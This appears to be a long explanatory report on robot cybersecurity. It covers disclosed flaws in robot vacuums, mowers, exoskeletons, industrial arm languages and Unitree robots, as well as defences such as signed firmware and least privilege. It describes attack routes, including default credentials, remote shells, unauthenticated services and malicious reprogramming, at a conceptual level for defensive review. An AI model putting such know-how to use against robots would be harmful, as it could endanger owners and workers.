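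tokay0 says he sent SharkNinja the details on 11 March 2026 and that in July the company was still promising a date for a fix. He published on 13 July, and the fix came a week later. SharkNinja told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed" the flaw (*Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*). Modern Robotics found no public evidence that criminals had used it.

Something similar had already happened to the DJI Romo vacuum in February. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal was only trying to steer his own vacuum with a game controller, with help from an AI coding assistant. According to Tom's Hardware, the flaw exposed about 6,700 vacuums, and DJI fixed it within weeks.

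The default passwords that Mobile Industrial Robots printed in its manuals gave access to more of its wheeled carriers than the MiR100. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10270* (2020), a record written by Alias Robotics, confirms the flaw in the MiR200 as well, and the maker said it might also affect the MiR250, MiR500 and MiR1000. Each number is the carrier's maximum load in kilograms, so the same flaw may have exposed machines that carry from 100 kg to a tonne.

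Changing people's passwords is not always enough to protect a robot if other credentials depend on them. The keys that other programs use to communicate with MiR carriers were calculated directly from the published default passwords, according to GCVE's *CVE-2020-10274* (2020). Anyone who had the manual and knew the method could work out a valid key. The fault also affects several products from Enabled Robotics, which mounts robot arms on mobile bases, so it spread from a narrow product to a more general one.

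Across these mowers, vacuums, hospital carriers and an exoskeleton, the entry points had little to do with how many things the robot could do. The cases can't show how often single-purpose robots are insecure, because researchers seldom publish failed break-ins.

### What a hijacker gets

The other half of the claim is that a narrow robot does less harm after a takeover. This is largely true of the physical harm a robot vacuum can do. A 4 kg vacuum moving at 0.3 metres per second has a kinetic energy (½mv²) of about 0.2 joules, roughly that of a tennis ball dropped from 30 centimetres. It might trip someone, but changing its firmware can't make it much heavier or its motors much stronger.

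A 90 kg yard robot moving at 1 metre per second has about 45 joules of kinetic energy, some 250 times as much, and it may also have blades turning underneath. Its purpose is narrow, since it only looks after a yard, but it carries a dangerous tool whenever it is mowing. Makris demonstrated the danger by having his own Yarbo run him over, according to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026). TechSpot reports that he could also restart a robot remotely after its owner had used the emergency shutdown, so an owner standing next to the machine could not rely on the control that matters most in a takeover.

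The window cleaner is light, and the harm from switching off its suction would depend on the window's height and who was standing below. The researchers showed that they could control the motors, but did not report trying this on a real window. A safety rope, if the owner has attached one, would hold the robot whatever its software did. The robot's narrow set of connections also limits the damage, because Bluetooth has a short range, whereas someone could have sent commands to Hookii's internet-connected mowers from anywhere.

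The exoskeleton is strapped to a person, who may be walking down a mountain. Some of its Bluetooth commands control the motors, and the researchers found what looked like an arithmetic error in the app that could reverse a motor setting. They did not confirm this with a working attack. Even without a reversal, a sudden change in assistance on steep ground could cause a fall, though the motors' strength limits how hard they can push.

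An intruder with the safety controller's default password could keep a MiR carrier from stopping for people. The carrier only drives from one place to another, but it is heavy and could injure someone if it doesn't stop.

The harm from stolen information has little to do with a robot's strength, so a vacuum's weak body doesn't limit it. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) points out that the maps stored on Shark vacuums reveal how often people use different areas of the home, and that the Wi-Fi password could let an intruder reach the other devices there.

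The Hookii mower sent its position over an unencrypted connection every 30 seconds, and the test unit held 456 MB of three-dimensional maps of the property. An outside computer had also stayed connected to the maker's server for 49 days and downloaded 725 MB, but the researchers did not establish who was using it or why. The exoskeleton's exposed data included owners' email addresses and usage histories. A password found in its app's memory opened the maker's support mailbox, which held an estimated 3,300 emails, some containing recovery codes for the company's payment and shop accounts.

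The number of jobs a robot is sold to do is a poor guide to how much harm an attacker could do by taking it over. It is a better guide for a robot vacuum than for a robot mower because cleaning floors happens to need a small, weak machine.

### Signs that a narrow product is general underneath

A reviewer usually sees the product's app and manual first, and both list the few things the robot is supposed to do. Several signs suggest that the machine can do much more.

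The most informative thing to check is whether the robot runs a full operating system. The Yarbo, the Hookii mower and the Shark vacuums can all run programs unrelated to their jobs, which is why SlashGear warns that attackers could add hijacked Yarbos to a botnet, a network of hacked computers used for crimes such as flooding websites with traffic. A buyer can ask the maker for a list of the software components and their versions, which also shows whether the maker keeps them up to date. The open-source licence notices in a manual or app often identify the operating system too, because makers who ship Linux have to include its licence.

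Another weakness is a debugging service that still works in the finished product. Developers need one while they build a robot, and leaving it on takes the maker no extra work. The Hookii mower had one open on the network, and the exoskeleton had a debug mode that a command could turn on in units already sold. A security tester can check for open network services in minutes, but finding a hidden debug command requires taking apart the app or the firmware.

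A radio that a robot does not need for its job gives an outsider another way into the robot. The Hookii mower has Wi-Fi, but it also has a mobile-phone modem that connects to the internet independently, and the researchers found no documented way for the owner to switch the modem off. An owner who blocks the mower on the home router may wrongly believe it is offline. The modem may have a good use, such as keeping contact at the far end of a large garden, so the reviewer should ask what it is for and whether the owner can disable it.

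The same question applies to sensors. A vacuum can navigate with a laser scanner or a few simple detectors. A camera adds convenience but also lets a hijacker see inside the home. What the robot does with its sensor data matters as much as the hardware. The window cleaner does not need to send its position on the glass to a remote server, but its cloud service had a field for position data, which the robot was supposed to send every 0.7 seconds, and fields for the cleaning schedule and the location of its dock.

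The clearest sign is a remote shell, which lets someone elsewhere type commands to the robot's operating system. A robot with one accepts any instruction its computer can carry out, so it is generally programmed for anyone with access to the shell, even if its owner can only press "start" and "dock". Yarbo had built one for its support staff. Shark's was less obvious because the commands travelled in an ordinary field of the status record that the cloud keeps for each vacuum. About 674,000 vacuums, roughly 44% of those tokay0 saw in one cloud region, appeared to have this feature, and he thought the true number was probably higher.

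Owners can run a simpler check by disconnecting the robot and seeing what still works. A Shark vacuum without Wi-Fi loses its app, schedules and maps but still cleans the floor, so a good part of its attack surface is there only for convenience. But an offline robot may miss security fixes. When Yarbo released its first fixes, it told owners they could keep their robots offline without losing the warranty but would have to connect them briefly to receive the update.

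## Choosing how much an industrial robot's programming language can do

Factories buy industrial arms because they can be reprogrammed for new jobs, and every large manufacturer supplies a language for programming them. The language's designer has to choose how much a program can do besides move the arm. Any extra ability that helps the factory's programmers also helps an intruder who gets a program onto the controller, the computer that drives the arm.

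### From taught positions to task programs

An arm can do a job that never varies by replaying positions a worker has taught it. But counting parts or handling a missing one takes more than a list of positions, so programmers also write task programs at a desk, often test them in a simulation, and then load them onto the controller. Most of the languages they use resemble BASIC or ALGOL, two early general-purpose languages, with extra instructions for movement.

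Pogliani, Maggi and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Insecure Code Patterns in Industrial Robot Programs*, the founding study of these languages' security, show how simple a task program can be. Their example, which they wrote for both ABB and KUKA arms, amounts to this in plain words:

- Do the following ten times:
  - Move to point A.
  - Wait 4 seconds.
  - Move to point B, 20 centimetres away.
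  - Wait 5 seconds.

The ABB version moves the arm at 100 millimetres per second, so each crossing takes about 2 seconds and the whole loop a little over two minutes. The program needs no files or network, but it can still do harm if someone changes a coordinate and the arm swings into a fixture. Limiting the language to movement therefore does not make a strong arm safe.

Few buyers would be content with a language that small. Suppose an arm must pick metal castings out of a bin. The castings lie at odd angles, so the program must be able to receive the position of each one from a camera system. The buyer wants to trace defective products, so the program must write a log and perhaps send it to another computer. If the factory makes thirty variants of the casting, the programmer will want a separate module for each and a short main program that loads the right one. The programmer may also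 give the routines names that share a prefix and end in the part number, so that the program can build the name and call the routine directly.

### Eight languages compared

Pogliani and colleagues read the manuals and studied real programs for the languages of eight leading manufacturers. They recorded which of five abilities each language offers.

| Language | Manufacturer | Read and write files | List directories | Load code at run time | Call a routine by name | Communicate |
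|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPID | ABB | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| KAREL | FANUC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PDL2 | Comau | Yes | Indirectly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PacScript | Denso | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| KRL | KUKA | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| MELFA BASIC | Mitsubishi | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| AS | Kawasaki | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| URScript | Universal Robots | No | No | No | No | Yes |

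All eight languages let a program exchange data with other machines, since a robot arm that can't do this is of little use on a modern production line. The languages differ most in whether a program can load new code while it runs. Four allow this, and all four also let a program call a routine by name.

The table overstates what some installed robots could do, because not every factory installed the software for network sockets (the ordinary means of exchanging data over a network). ABB sold it as an optional package, and KUKA and FANUC supplied theirs as extensions. The table understates what Universal Robots' arms can do, because engineers can program them in mainstream languages such as Java and Python as well as in URScript, as Maggi and Pogliani point out in a companion report, *Rogue Automation*.

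The researchers objected to the lack of any restriction on who uses these abilities, not to manufacturers offering them, since programmers can use them securely. Maggi and Pogliani had expected the controller to stop a program that tried a sensitive operation without the right authorisation, but they found that the controllers had no such mechanism. A controller could check whether a user was allowed to load or start a program, but a running program could use everything the language offered. One controller required a password on first start-up, but the password controlled only what a local operator could do.

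### Combinations that allow malware

A task program can behave like malware if it can both communicate and load code at run time, because it can then fetch instructions that were not in it when the factory approved it and run them as part of its normal work. The languages of ABB, Comau, Denso and FANUC had both features. An intruder who replaced the whole task program would probably be noticed because the arm would stop doing its job, but a few lines added to a working program would leave the arm welding or packing as before.

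This would be malicious reprogramming, since the intruder uses the normal route for loading programs. Pogliani and colleagues assumed that an attacker could plant a program and did not study how. They suggest an attacker could do so by breaking into the storage where the factory keeps its programs, or into the systems of an integrator, the contractor that builds and programs robot installations.

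To check that the danger was real, Maggi and Pogliani used one of the languages to write a disarmed program that could look for other machines on the network, collect files and take new instructions from outside, and they limited its search to three addresses. They concluded that such a program could spread from one robot to another, but only under specific conditions, such as a flaw in the programs on the other robots. At the time, they knew of no real malware in any of these languages.

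Combining file reading with communication can also be harmful, because it lets a program steal data. For example, a log of an arm's movements may reveal how a company makes its product. Five of the languages offer both abilities, but KUKA's restricts the form of the messages, and Mitsubishi's does not let a program choose which computer it contacts. Two languages with the same entries in the table can therefore offer different opportunities for theft.

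Maggi and Pogliani argue that limiting what a robot's programs can do helps even when an attacker can change those programs, and they compare this to permissions on a phone. A malicious app that gets past an app store's checks still needs permission to use the microphone or read files, so it can do only what the owner allows unless it breaks out of those restrictions. The comparison holds for data theft and for malware that spreads, but it is weaker for physical harm, because a task program must be allowed to move the arm.

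### Security flaws in ordinary task programs

Programmers can also create security flaws by accident. Pogliani and colleagues wrote a tool that looks for such flaws in task programs without running them. It works out the order in which instructions can run, including jumps between routines. Then it marks any data that comes from outside and follows it from variable to variable. If marked data reaches a sensitive instruction unchecked, the tool reports a flaw. A typical example is a program that receives coordinates over the network and passes them straight to a movement instruction.

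The researchers collected public programs in RAPID and KRL from code-sharing sites and web searches. They kept those that received data over the network, which left 22 projects with 91 files and 16,551 lines of code. The tool found flaws in 10 of the 14 RAPID projects and 6 of the 8 KRL projects. In most of them, anyone on the same network who could send data to the program could move the arm. The programs that connect arms to ROS or other outside software were especially weak, and the researchers found no login or limit on the coordinates in any of them.

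The most striking case was a web server written in RAPID that ABB had offered in its app store for robots. A flaw let outsiders read files they were not supposed to reach, including the controller's configuration. ABB removed the app after the researchers reported the flaw, but a few hundred users had already downloaded it, and Maggi and Pogliani found people still sharing it on a forum. Nobody involved meant any harm, but RAPID was general enough to write a web server in, and the app store distributed the flawed program to people who used it on their robots.

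The proportions, about 70% to 75%, do not describe factories, because companies rarely publish their production programs and the sample is mostly demonstrations, teaching material and connecting software. The figures fall to 45% for RAPID and 12% for KRL if public programs that took in no network data are included. The tool found no flaws in the largest project in the sample, 7,165 lines for stacking pallets. Still, people copy public examples, and these programmers gave little thought to security. Only 2.3% of pages on 11 automation forums contained words such as "security", "vulnerability" or "attack".

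The tool also gave false alarms in one program because it lost track of where a shared routine returned to. It missed a flaw in another program, in which one part received the coordinates and a second part, running at the same time, moved the arm. A more serious gap is that an outsider could steer the arm even when the program has no flaws for the tool to find, because two KUKA features let the controller take movement data directly from the network. Of 41 KRL programs that did not read network data themselves, 15 used one of these features and 13 used the other.

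What an attacker could do with such a flaw depends on the arm's safety system. Maggi and Pogliani deliberately misconfigured the safety system of an arm in their laboratory and sent the arm false coordinates, which made it hit an object hard enough to lose its end-effector. When the safety system was set up properly, the arm stopped every time. Nobody would have been hurt, but each stop would have interrupted production, which may be enough for an attacker to extort money from a factory.

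### What manufacturers have changed since 2020

Manufacturers have since put more effort into protecting the controller than into restricting what programs can do, and at least one has made its language more general.

FANUC's own language, KAREL, already had all five abilities. According to FANUC's *R-50iA Supports Python* (2025), the company's new controller also runs Python programs as a standard function, without a PC, including programs that read and write files and communicate. Engineers start them from an ordinary task program. Python can do little that KAREL could not, but far more people know it. This probably makes both useful and malicious programs easier to write, though an attacker would still need to know the particular robot and factory. Programs may also be easier to check, because Python has mature tools for finding insecure code, which the manufacturers' own languages lacked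 in 2020.

The same controller is better protected against unauthorised access. FANUC's *R-50iA Controller* describes password-based user accounts, encrypted file transfer and third-party certification to two parts of IEC 62443, an international security standard for industrial equipment. One part covers how manufacturers develop their products, and the other covers the security functions a component must have.

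KUKA has made a similar choice. *KUKA Unveils Future-Proof Robot Controller at Global Industrie*, in the trade magazine DirectIndustry, describes a controller with a Linux-based operating system, encrypted system files and locked USB ports. Mickael Gremy, a technical manager at KUKA France, told the magazine that "the programming language is exactly the same" and that customers could copy their old programs across. This saves customers a good deal of work, but an old program that accepts any coordinates from the network will still do so on the new controller. Gremy added that in his view nobody could tamper with the system, which is a strong claim given that the machine still runs whatever task program an authorised person loads.

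In July KUKA (2026) announced that robot systems running its iiQKA.OS2 operating system had reached Security Level 2 under the component part of IEC 62443. Level 2 means protection against deliberate attackers with simple methods, few resources and general skills. Maggi and Pogliani considered a more capable attacker who knows the target factory and can spend between $20,000 and $250,000 on a test laboratory. Level 2 certification is useful against casual intruders, who are more common, but it doesn't show whether a robot could withstand an attacker like theirs.

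ABB's *Security guidelines* tell developers whose PC software connects to its controllers to change default passwords at once and to give users and applications only the permissions they need, which is the principle of least privilege. This advice covers who connects to the controller from outside, not what a RAPID program may do once it is running.

Many factories will not benefit from new controllers for years. Foundry Management & Technology's *Next-Generation Robotics Control Platform* reports that ABB planned to phase out its older IRC5 controller in June 2026 but to support existing ones with parts and service for the robots' remaining lives. The 2020 comparison therefore still matters to anyone reviewing an older production line.

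### A small language on an exposed controller

The programming language for Universal Robots' cobots had only one of the five abilities. If a small language were enough to keep a robot under control, these cobots should have been among the hardest to take over.

The limits of URScript did not protect a UR3, Universal Robots' small arm, from the attack that Mayoral-Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019) demonstrated in *Industrial robot ransomware*. Ransomware locks a computer or its data until the victim pays. The researchers did not need a URScript program to get in. They gained root access through unpatched flaws, either from a USB port on the teach pendant or from the robot's local network. They could then change the passwords, switch off the normal safety configuration, cover the screen with a message and encrypt the factory's programs.

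The researchers presented the attack in December 2019 at an industrial robotics conference in Stuttgart, with the manufacturer, Universal Robots, in the audience. They did not release the software, and they knew of no patch at the time. Universal Robots had said earlier that it had patched flaws that IOActive reported in 2017, but the team found several of them still open on the model it tested. Most of the team worked for Alias Robotics, which was developing a product to protect these robots, so the team's count of more than 300 new flaws calls for caution.

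The Dashboard Server, a separate service on the same manufacturer's controllers, lets other computers manage the robot. Enginsight's *CVE-2020-10265* (2020) records that it required no login, although it could start and stop programs, shut the robot down and reset safety stops. The 9.8-rated flaw that the company announced in May 2026 was also in this service and let strangers run commands on the controller. According to Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), the service passed text from outsiders to the operating system without filtering out characters that have a special meaning there. Version 5.25.1 of the robot's software, PolyScope 5, fixes this flaw.

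Universal Robots points out that the owner must have switched the service on and that its arms are not meant to be directly accessible from the internet. Nobody had reported an attack at the time of the announcement. But Vera Mens of the security firm Claroty, who found the flaw, said in SecurityWeek's article *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* that customers connect the arms to central management systems and other equipment, often on networks with no internal barriers. An intruder who gets into one machine on such a network may be able to reach every cobot. She also described the control box as a general-purpose Linux computer, so an attacker who can run commands on it can do far more than the one thing URScript allows.

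KUKA's controllers had a comparable flaw. The company's programming language, KRL, could not load code at run time, but before version 8.6.5 of the system software, the controllers' service for engineering software had no way to restrict access. KUKA (2022) rated this flaw 9.8 as well and provided solutions.

Summing chance times harm, as in the earlier section on attack surfaces, shows why a smaller language helps less than it seems to. Suppose that in a given year an intruder has a 2% chance of taking over a robot through a planted task program and a 3% chance through a service interface, and that either takeover would cause 10 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A smaller language that halves the harm a planted program can do reduces the total to 0.4, a fifth less. Closing the service interface would be better, since it would reduce the total to 0.2.

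### The manufacturers' case for openness

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that when they confronted Universal Robots' representatives about the ransomware, the representatives replied that the robot "is designed to be open" and that the researchers were merely disabling features. They also quote a product manager, Jacob Bom Madsen, who was "proud to have a fairly open architecture" because it let integrators and partner companies develop what they needed. The company's critics are the source for both remarks, but the argument for openness deserves an answer.

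A cobot arrives as just an arm. An integrator adds a gripper, a camera, a conveyor and the programs that make them work together, often connecting machines from several manufacturers. The robot's manufacturer can't foresee every combination. If the robot's controller can't exchange data with a customer's equipment, the customer will buy a different arm or put an extra computer between the arm and the equipment. FANUC makes the same case. Plastikmedia's *FANUC Launches Dedicated Driver to Accelerate Physical AI Adoption* reports that the company has published free software for controlling its robots through ROS 2 and presents this, along with Python, as a way to bring advances in AI to industrial robots.

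A drawback of closing the controller is that the extra computer can become the weak point. Mayoral-Vilches, Pinzger and colleagues (2020), in *Can ROS be used securely in industry?*, built a simulated assembly line of Universal Robots arms connected through the original ROS and protected it according to official recommendations. Four groups of attacks still compromised the middleware, and all but one gave the attackers control of most of the robots. Some robots resisted the attacks, which left the researchers optimistic that companies could secure such installations.

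The argument for openness supports letting programs communicate and publishing how the interfaces work, but it is a poor reason to leave out a login, since an integrator who has to enter a password can still connect a camera. Integrators needed the management service on Universal Robots' controllers, but they did not benefit from the flaws that let strangers run commands through it. The argument has more force against restrictions on the language itself, because some customer may be using any ability that a designer removes.

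### Options between a closed and an unrestricted language

Designers can keep most of a programming language's useful abilities and limit how programs use them. Each way of doing this has a drawback for the manufacturer or the integrator.

Typed messages restrict the form of the data a program exchanges. In KUKA's network extension, a program can send and receive only structured text or binary data whose parts have agreed types, such as a decimal number for each joint angle. Programmers no longer have to write their own error-prone code to parse messages, but the integrator has to define the message format in advance and update it on both sides when something changes.

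The public KRL programs show the limits of this measure. They used KUKA's typed messages, and 6 of the 8 still let an outsider move the arm. A type check rejects a word where a number should be, but it accepts both 17 and 170 degrees, so the program also has to check that each value is in a sensible range for the job. Maggi and Pogliani rewrote one vulnerable KUKA program to do this. The check takes a few lines, but the programmer has to know the right limits for that installation and change them whenever someone moves the equipment. An attacker can still send wrong values within the range.

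Network settings that a program cannot change prevent it from contacting unapproved computers. In Mitsubishi's and Kawasaki's languages, a person sets the address and port of each connection in the robot's configuration, and the program can use only those connections. A program planted by an attacker could not easily send a factory's logs to an unknown server. However, when the factory replaces its logging server, somebody must change the settings on every arm. The settings also do not protect against an intruder who has taken over the approved computer or can impersonate it, since the robot would accept that computer's data as usual.

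Giving each program its own permissions would protect best against planted code. Pogliani and colleagues propose that programs declare the sensitive abilities they need, as phone apps do, and that the controller refuse any others. The program for picking castings could receive data from the camera and write to its log, but it couldn't load new code or read other programs' files. A reviewer could then read a short declaration before looking at the whole program. The declaration would do little to restrict the arm's movements, since every program needs to move the arm.

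No manufacturer in the 2020 comparison offered a system in which programs declare the permissions they need, and this is the hardest option to add later. Each language has its own set of sensitive instructions, and existing programs contain no declarations, so strict enforcement would break the manufacturer's promise that old programs will still work. The manufacturer could let old programs run without limits for some years, but then an intruder would plant an old-style program. A phone can ask its owner to approve an unusual request from an app, but when an arm runs on a night shift there may be nobody to ask, so the integrator would have to settle every permission in advance.

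Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggested an easier-to-build version for Universal Robots, in which the controller's Linux system limits each program to a profile of allowed actions. Linux already has this feature, but it applies profiles to programs that the operating system runs separately. A controller may instead run all its task programs inside one larger program that interprets them. In that case, a single profile would cover them all and have to allow everything that any of them needs. The profile would still help separate the task programs from the rest of the controller.

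A factory can review a task program before putting it into service without waiting for the manufacturer. Maggi and Pogliani list questions that should have clear answers by then:

- Does the program take in data from outside the controller, or produce data that other systems process?
- Does it stay the same, or does it load modules while it runs?
- Who wrote it, and who had access to it before it reached the robot?
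- Which users may run, read or change it?

In one study, 20 industry experts said that most automation code changes only when a factory rebuilds the production line, so one careful review can remain valid for years. The study's prototype analysis tool checked thousands of lines in seconds, but it covered only two languages, and a person still has to judge its findings. A review is much less useful when a program can load code at run time, because the reviewer can't inspect code that hasn't loaded yet. A factory that relies on reviews therefore has a good reason to choose a language without that ability or to forbid its use. It also needs to know that the robot is running the program the reviewer read, which code signing can ensure.

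The last option is to deliver robots with optional interfaces switched off. Universal Robots' *Cybersecurity Threat Assessment* describes this approach for PolyScope X, the company's newer software, in which an administrator must enable each network service. Separate passwords protect administration, operating mode changes and safety settings. The company acknowledges that some interfaces still cannot authenticate or encrypt communication, so an administrator who enables one of these must also protect the network around it.

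The setting is easy for the manufacturer to adopt, but integrators often change it when they start work. The instructions from MathWorks for connecting its engineering software to Universal Robots arms tell users to enable the Dashboard Server and two other interfaces. Customers have a good reason to follow them, but doing so turns on the service later found to have the 9.8 flaw. Existing robots may not benefit from secure defaults. Universal Robots adopted them for PolyScope 5 with version 5.17, but its *Securely enable external access to services on UR cobots* explains that updating an older robot does not change its settings.

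The switch must also do what the screen shows. In March 2026 the company warned customers in a *Safety Notice* that versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0 kept running services that the screen showed as disabled. The firewall, which blocks outside connections, worked correctly and was closed by default, so this mattered only if someone had opened it by hand, perhaps believing that the services were off. Some services also accepted remote commands while a worker was guiding the arm with the teach pendant, when the robot should have refused them. An unexpected movement at that moment could injure or kill the worker. The company found the fault in its own tests, had no reports of accidents and fixed it in version 5.25.1.

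Two months later, the company's advice on CVE-2026-8153 included switching off the Dashboard Server if customers could not update immediately. On the affected versions, a customer who had manually opened the firewall could have followed that advice, seen the service marked as disabled and still been exposed. A reviewer can catch this by testing from another computer on the network whether the service still responds.

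## Deciding who may change the robot's software

Software enforces the limits on what a robot's task programs may do, so anyone who can replace the controller's firmware can remove those limits, along with any login or speed setting. A designer therefore has to decide who may change each layer of the software and build in a way to distinguish those people from everyone else.

### How a robot can refuse unauthorised changes

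The usual way is a digital signature. The maker generates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and puts the public key in every robot. The private key makes signatures and the public key can only check them, so an intruder who opens a robot and copies its public key gains nothing. To sign a firmware file, the maker computes a digest, a short number that depends on every bit of the file, and signs that:

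signature = sign(private key, digest(file))

The robot computes the digest of the file it receives and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. If anyone has changed a single bit, the digest differs and the robot rejects the file.

The robot must store its public key where no intruder can overwrite it, because someone who substituted their own key could then sign any update. Many chips have memory that the factory can write only once. A key stored there can't be swapped, but if a thief steals the matching private key, the maker can't change the public key in robots it has already sold. Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz describe a remedy in *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The original key authorizes a second key, which signs the updates. The maker can then lock the original private key in a safe and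 replace the second key if somebody steals it.

Secure boot uses the fixed key every time the robot starts. A small program in permanent memory runs first and checks the signature of the next program before starting it. Each program then checks the next in the same way, up to the robot's main software. Firmware that an intruder has overwritten will not run after a restart. Secure boot doesn't stop an intruder who gets in later through a flaw in the maker's own software, because that software has a valid signature. It also doesn't check anything outside the signed files, such as a speed setting, a task program or the weights of a learned model. The maker can sign those too, but a factory that edits its task programs every week would then need its own key.

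The robot also needs a way to recover when the check fails. If it simply refuses to start, an intruder who can corrupt the firmware can disable it. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran et al., 2021) identifies only two ways to recover. The start-up program can switch to another valid copy already on the device, or it can obtain a new one. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018) sets three aims for computer firmware: protection, detection and recovery.

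A robot's recovery mechanism must be inaccessible to intruders. In 2018 IOActive demonstrated ransomware on NAO and Pepper, two social robots made by SoftBank. The program interrupted the robots' work and disabled the factory reset, which an owner would probably have tried first.

Signed updates apply the same check before the robot installs anything. According to Moran et al., the device should check whether it trusts the author, whether the file is intact and meant for this device, and whether it is older than the software already running. Neither encryption nor checksums like those on the exoskeleton's updates can replace the signature, because neither proves who wrote a file. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), published by the group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), describes how the Chinese robot maker Unitree encrypted its update files with a key that anyone could work out from values built into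 the robots' software. The same key encrypted and decrypted the files, so anyone who had it could make an update that a robot could not tell from Unitree's.

NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* says the flaw appeared to affect every model Unitree was selling on 26 February 2026, and that nobody had publicly described a way to install such a file without the owner's knowledge. Neither entry lists a fix. AHA! recommends signatures. It did not notify Unitree before publishing, citing the company's past hostility to such reports.

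Signing software updates does not protect an owner from the maker's own decisions. Yarbo's updates reset the password on its yard robots to the one they all shared, and signing the updates would not have prevented this.

An old firmware file also has a genuine signature, so a robot that checks only the signature will install it, along with any security holes. Moran and colleagues therefore require each update to carry a number that only rises, and the robot refuses anything with a lower number. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme (2026) describes testing Unitree's Go2 robot dog in October 2025. He and a colleague put firmware V1.1.7 on their own robot because a flaw that others had published let them log in to it. Unitree already had V1.1.11 by the end of that month. A rising number would prevent this, but it would also stop owners from going back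 when a new version breaks something, unless the maker reissued the old software under a new number.

Giving each robot a separate key limits what a thief gains by taking one robot apart, but Hookii had not done this with its mowers. The server must also restrict what each key can do, which SharkNinja had failed to do for some of its vacuums.

Proof of ownership ties a robot to the person entitled to control it. The maker's server can record which account registered which robot, or the robot can require an action that only someone beside it can perform, such as holding down a button during pairing. The server's record does not protect the robot if someone steals the owner's password, and it becomes wrong if the owner sells the robot without telling the maker. The button does not stop a visitor who is alone with the robot from pairing with it.

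The last measure is to separate the rights to command, program and update the robot. In a hospital, nurses need to send the delivery robot to a ward, the contractor who installed it needs to change its routes, and the maker needs to replace its firmware. If one password covers all of this, anyone who reads it off a note on a nurse's screen can replace the firmware. Updates can also require approval from two parties. An early draft of the IETF's update architecture by Moran describes a firmware author who may not install software on critical equipment unless its operator agrees, so the device should reject an update that lacks the required signatures. A thief with the maker's private key then could not update the hospital's robots without the hospital's approval. However, the hospital's staff can seldom inspect what they approve, and an intruder who already has root access may be able to bypass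 the software that enforces the rights.

### Software that nobody can change

A designer could avoid the problem by putting the robot's software in permanent memory, as is common in simple devices. When NIST, the US standards institute, released its firmware guidelines, it noted that firmware is often permanent, so a device may rarely or never receive an update. An intruder can't overwrite such software, and a restart clears anything they left in working memory.

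But if nobody can change a robot's software, nobody can fix its flaws. If the HOBOT window cleaner's software were in permanent memory, its maker could never add the Bluetooth login it lacks, and a stranger could reconnect after every restart. A maker that can update its robots can add the login, but it must then protect the update channel, which an intruder who gets in first may block. Andreas Makris, who helped find a flaw in Unitree's robots in 2025, told IEEE Spectrum (*Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, 2025) that an intruder could use the flaw to block new firmware without the owner knowing.

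Requiring physical access for updates is a compromise. A technician can install new firmware from a USB stick or a laptop, but nobody can replace the software remotely. The file still needs a signature, because a passer-by could also plug in a USB stick. Moran et al. want the protection built into the file itself, so that it works the same way over a cable, a radio link or the internet.

To compare the three arrangements with invented figures, suppose a company will use 500 robots of one model for five more years. Researchers then publish a flaw that gives each robot a 1% chance of takeover every month until it gets a fix.

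- With permanent software, each robot's chance is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%, so the company should expect to lose control of about 226 robots.
- If each robot waits six months for a technician, the chance is about 6%, or 29 robots.
- If a remote update arrives after one month, the chance is 1%, or 5 robots.

Remote updates carry the risk that an intruder steals the signing key and takes over all 500 robots together. If the chance of this is 0.5% a year, it adds about 12 to the expected number of robots lost over five years, for a total of 17. Remote updates are still the best option, but only if a robot lost along with the whole fleet does less than about twice the harm of a robot lost alone. That is far from certain for a company whose robots keep a hospital or a warehouse running, so it might prefer technicians' visits or insist on approving each update itself.

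A designer can make a small part of the software permanent and leave the rest changeable. Moran et al. assume that the start-up program, or a minimal part of it, will never be updated, because a failed update could leave the device unable to start. That program checks all the other software, so a flaw in it remains for the life of the robot. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to keep protection mechanisms small therefore applies to this program, even in a humanoid with millions of lines of other code.

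The timing of an update also matters for robots, because a robot that restarts halfway through a lift may drop its load. Moran and colleagues let the signed instructions specify, for example, that the device should install the update only on Sunday at two in the morning, or shut down the equipment first.

### Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids

Unitree sells four-legged and humanoid robots, including EDU editions for universities and developers. Researchers have tested them more than most robots, partly because they are cheap enough to buy, and have found flaws involving nearly every measure described above.

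Unitree's discontinued Go1 robot dog used another company's service for remote access. According to Pandaily, hackers obtained the service's management keys and gained control, and Unitree left the service out of later models.

In September 2025 Makris and Kevin Finisterre published details of a flaw in the Bluetooth feature that connects Unitree's robots to Wi-Fi. The robots encrypted the set-up messages, but they all used the same keys, and anyone with those keys could get root access. The flaw affected both the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that the firmware of all Unitree models comes from the same original code. IEEE Spectrum reports that the researchers first wrote to Unitree in May and the company stopped answering in July. On 29 September Unitree said it had completed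 most of the fixes and would release them soon.

The Go2 flaws that Laflamme disclosed in February 2026 were in the feature for programming the robot. Owners can build routines from graphical blocks in the phone app, and a service on the robot runs them. On firmware V1.1.7, this service accepted programs without a login from anyone who could send messages on the robot's network, and ran them with root access. This allowed malicious reprogramming, and root access also made it possible to overwrite the operating system. A routine that makes the robot dance does not need that much access.

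When Laflamme reported this, Unitree asked him to repeat it on V1.1.11, where the ordinary edition no longer exposed the messages he had used. His demonstration failed, but that same day he and his colleague found another way to reach the service. The phone app kept the block routines in a database on the phone, and the robot would run a routine that someone had altered there. V1.1.11 had closed one route to the service but left the underlying weakness, which was that the service ran whatever reached it with full privileges.

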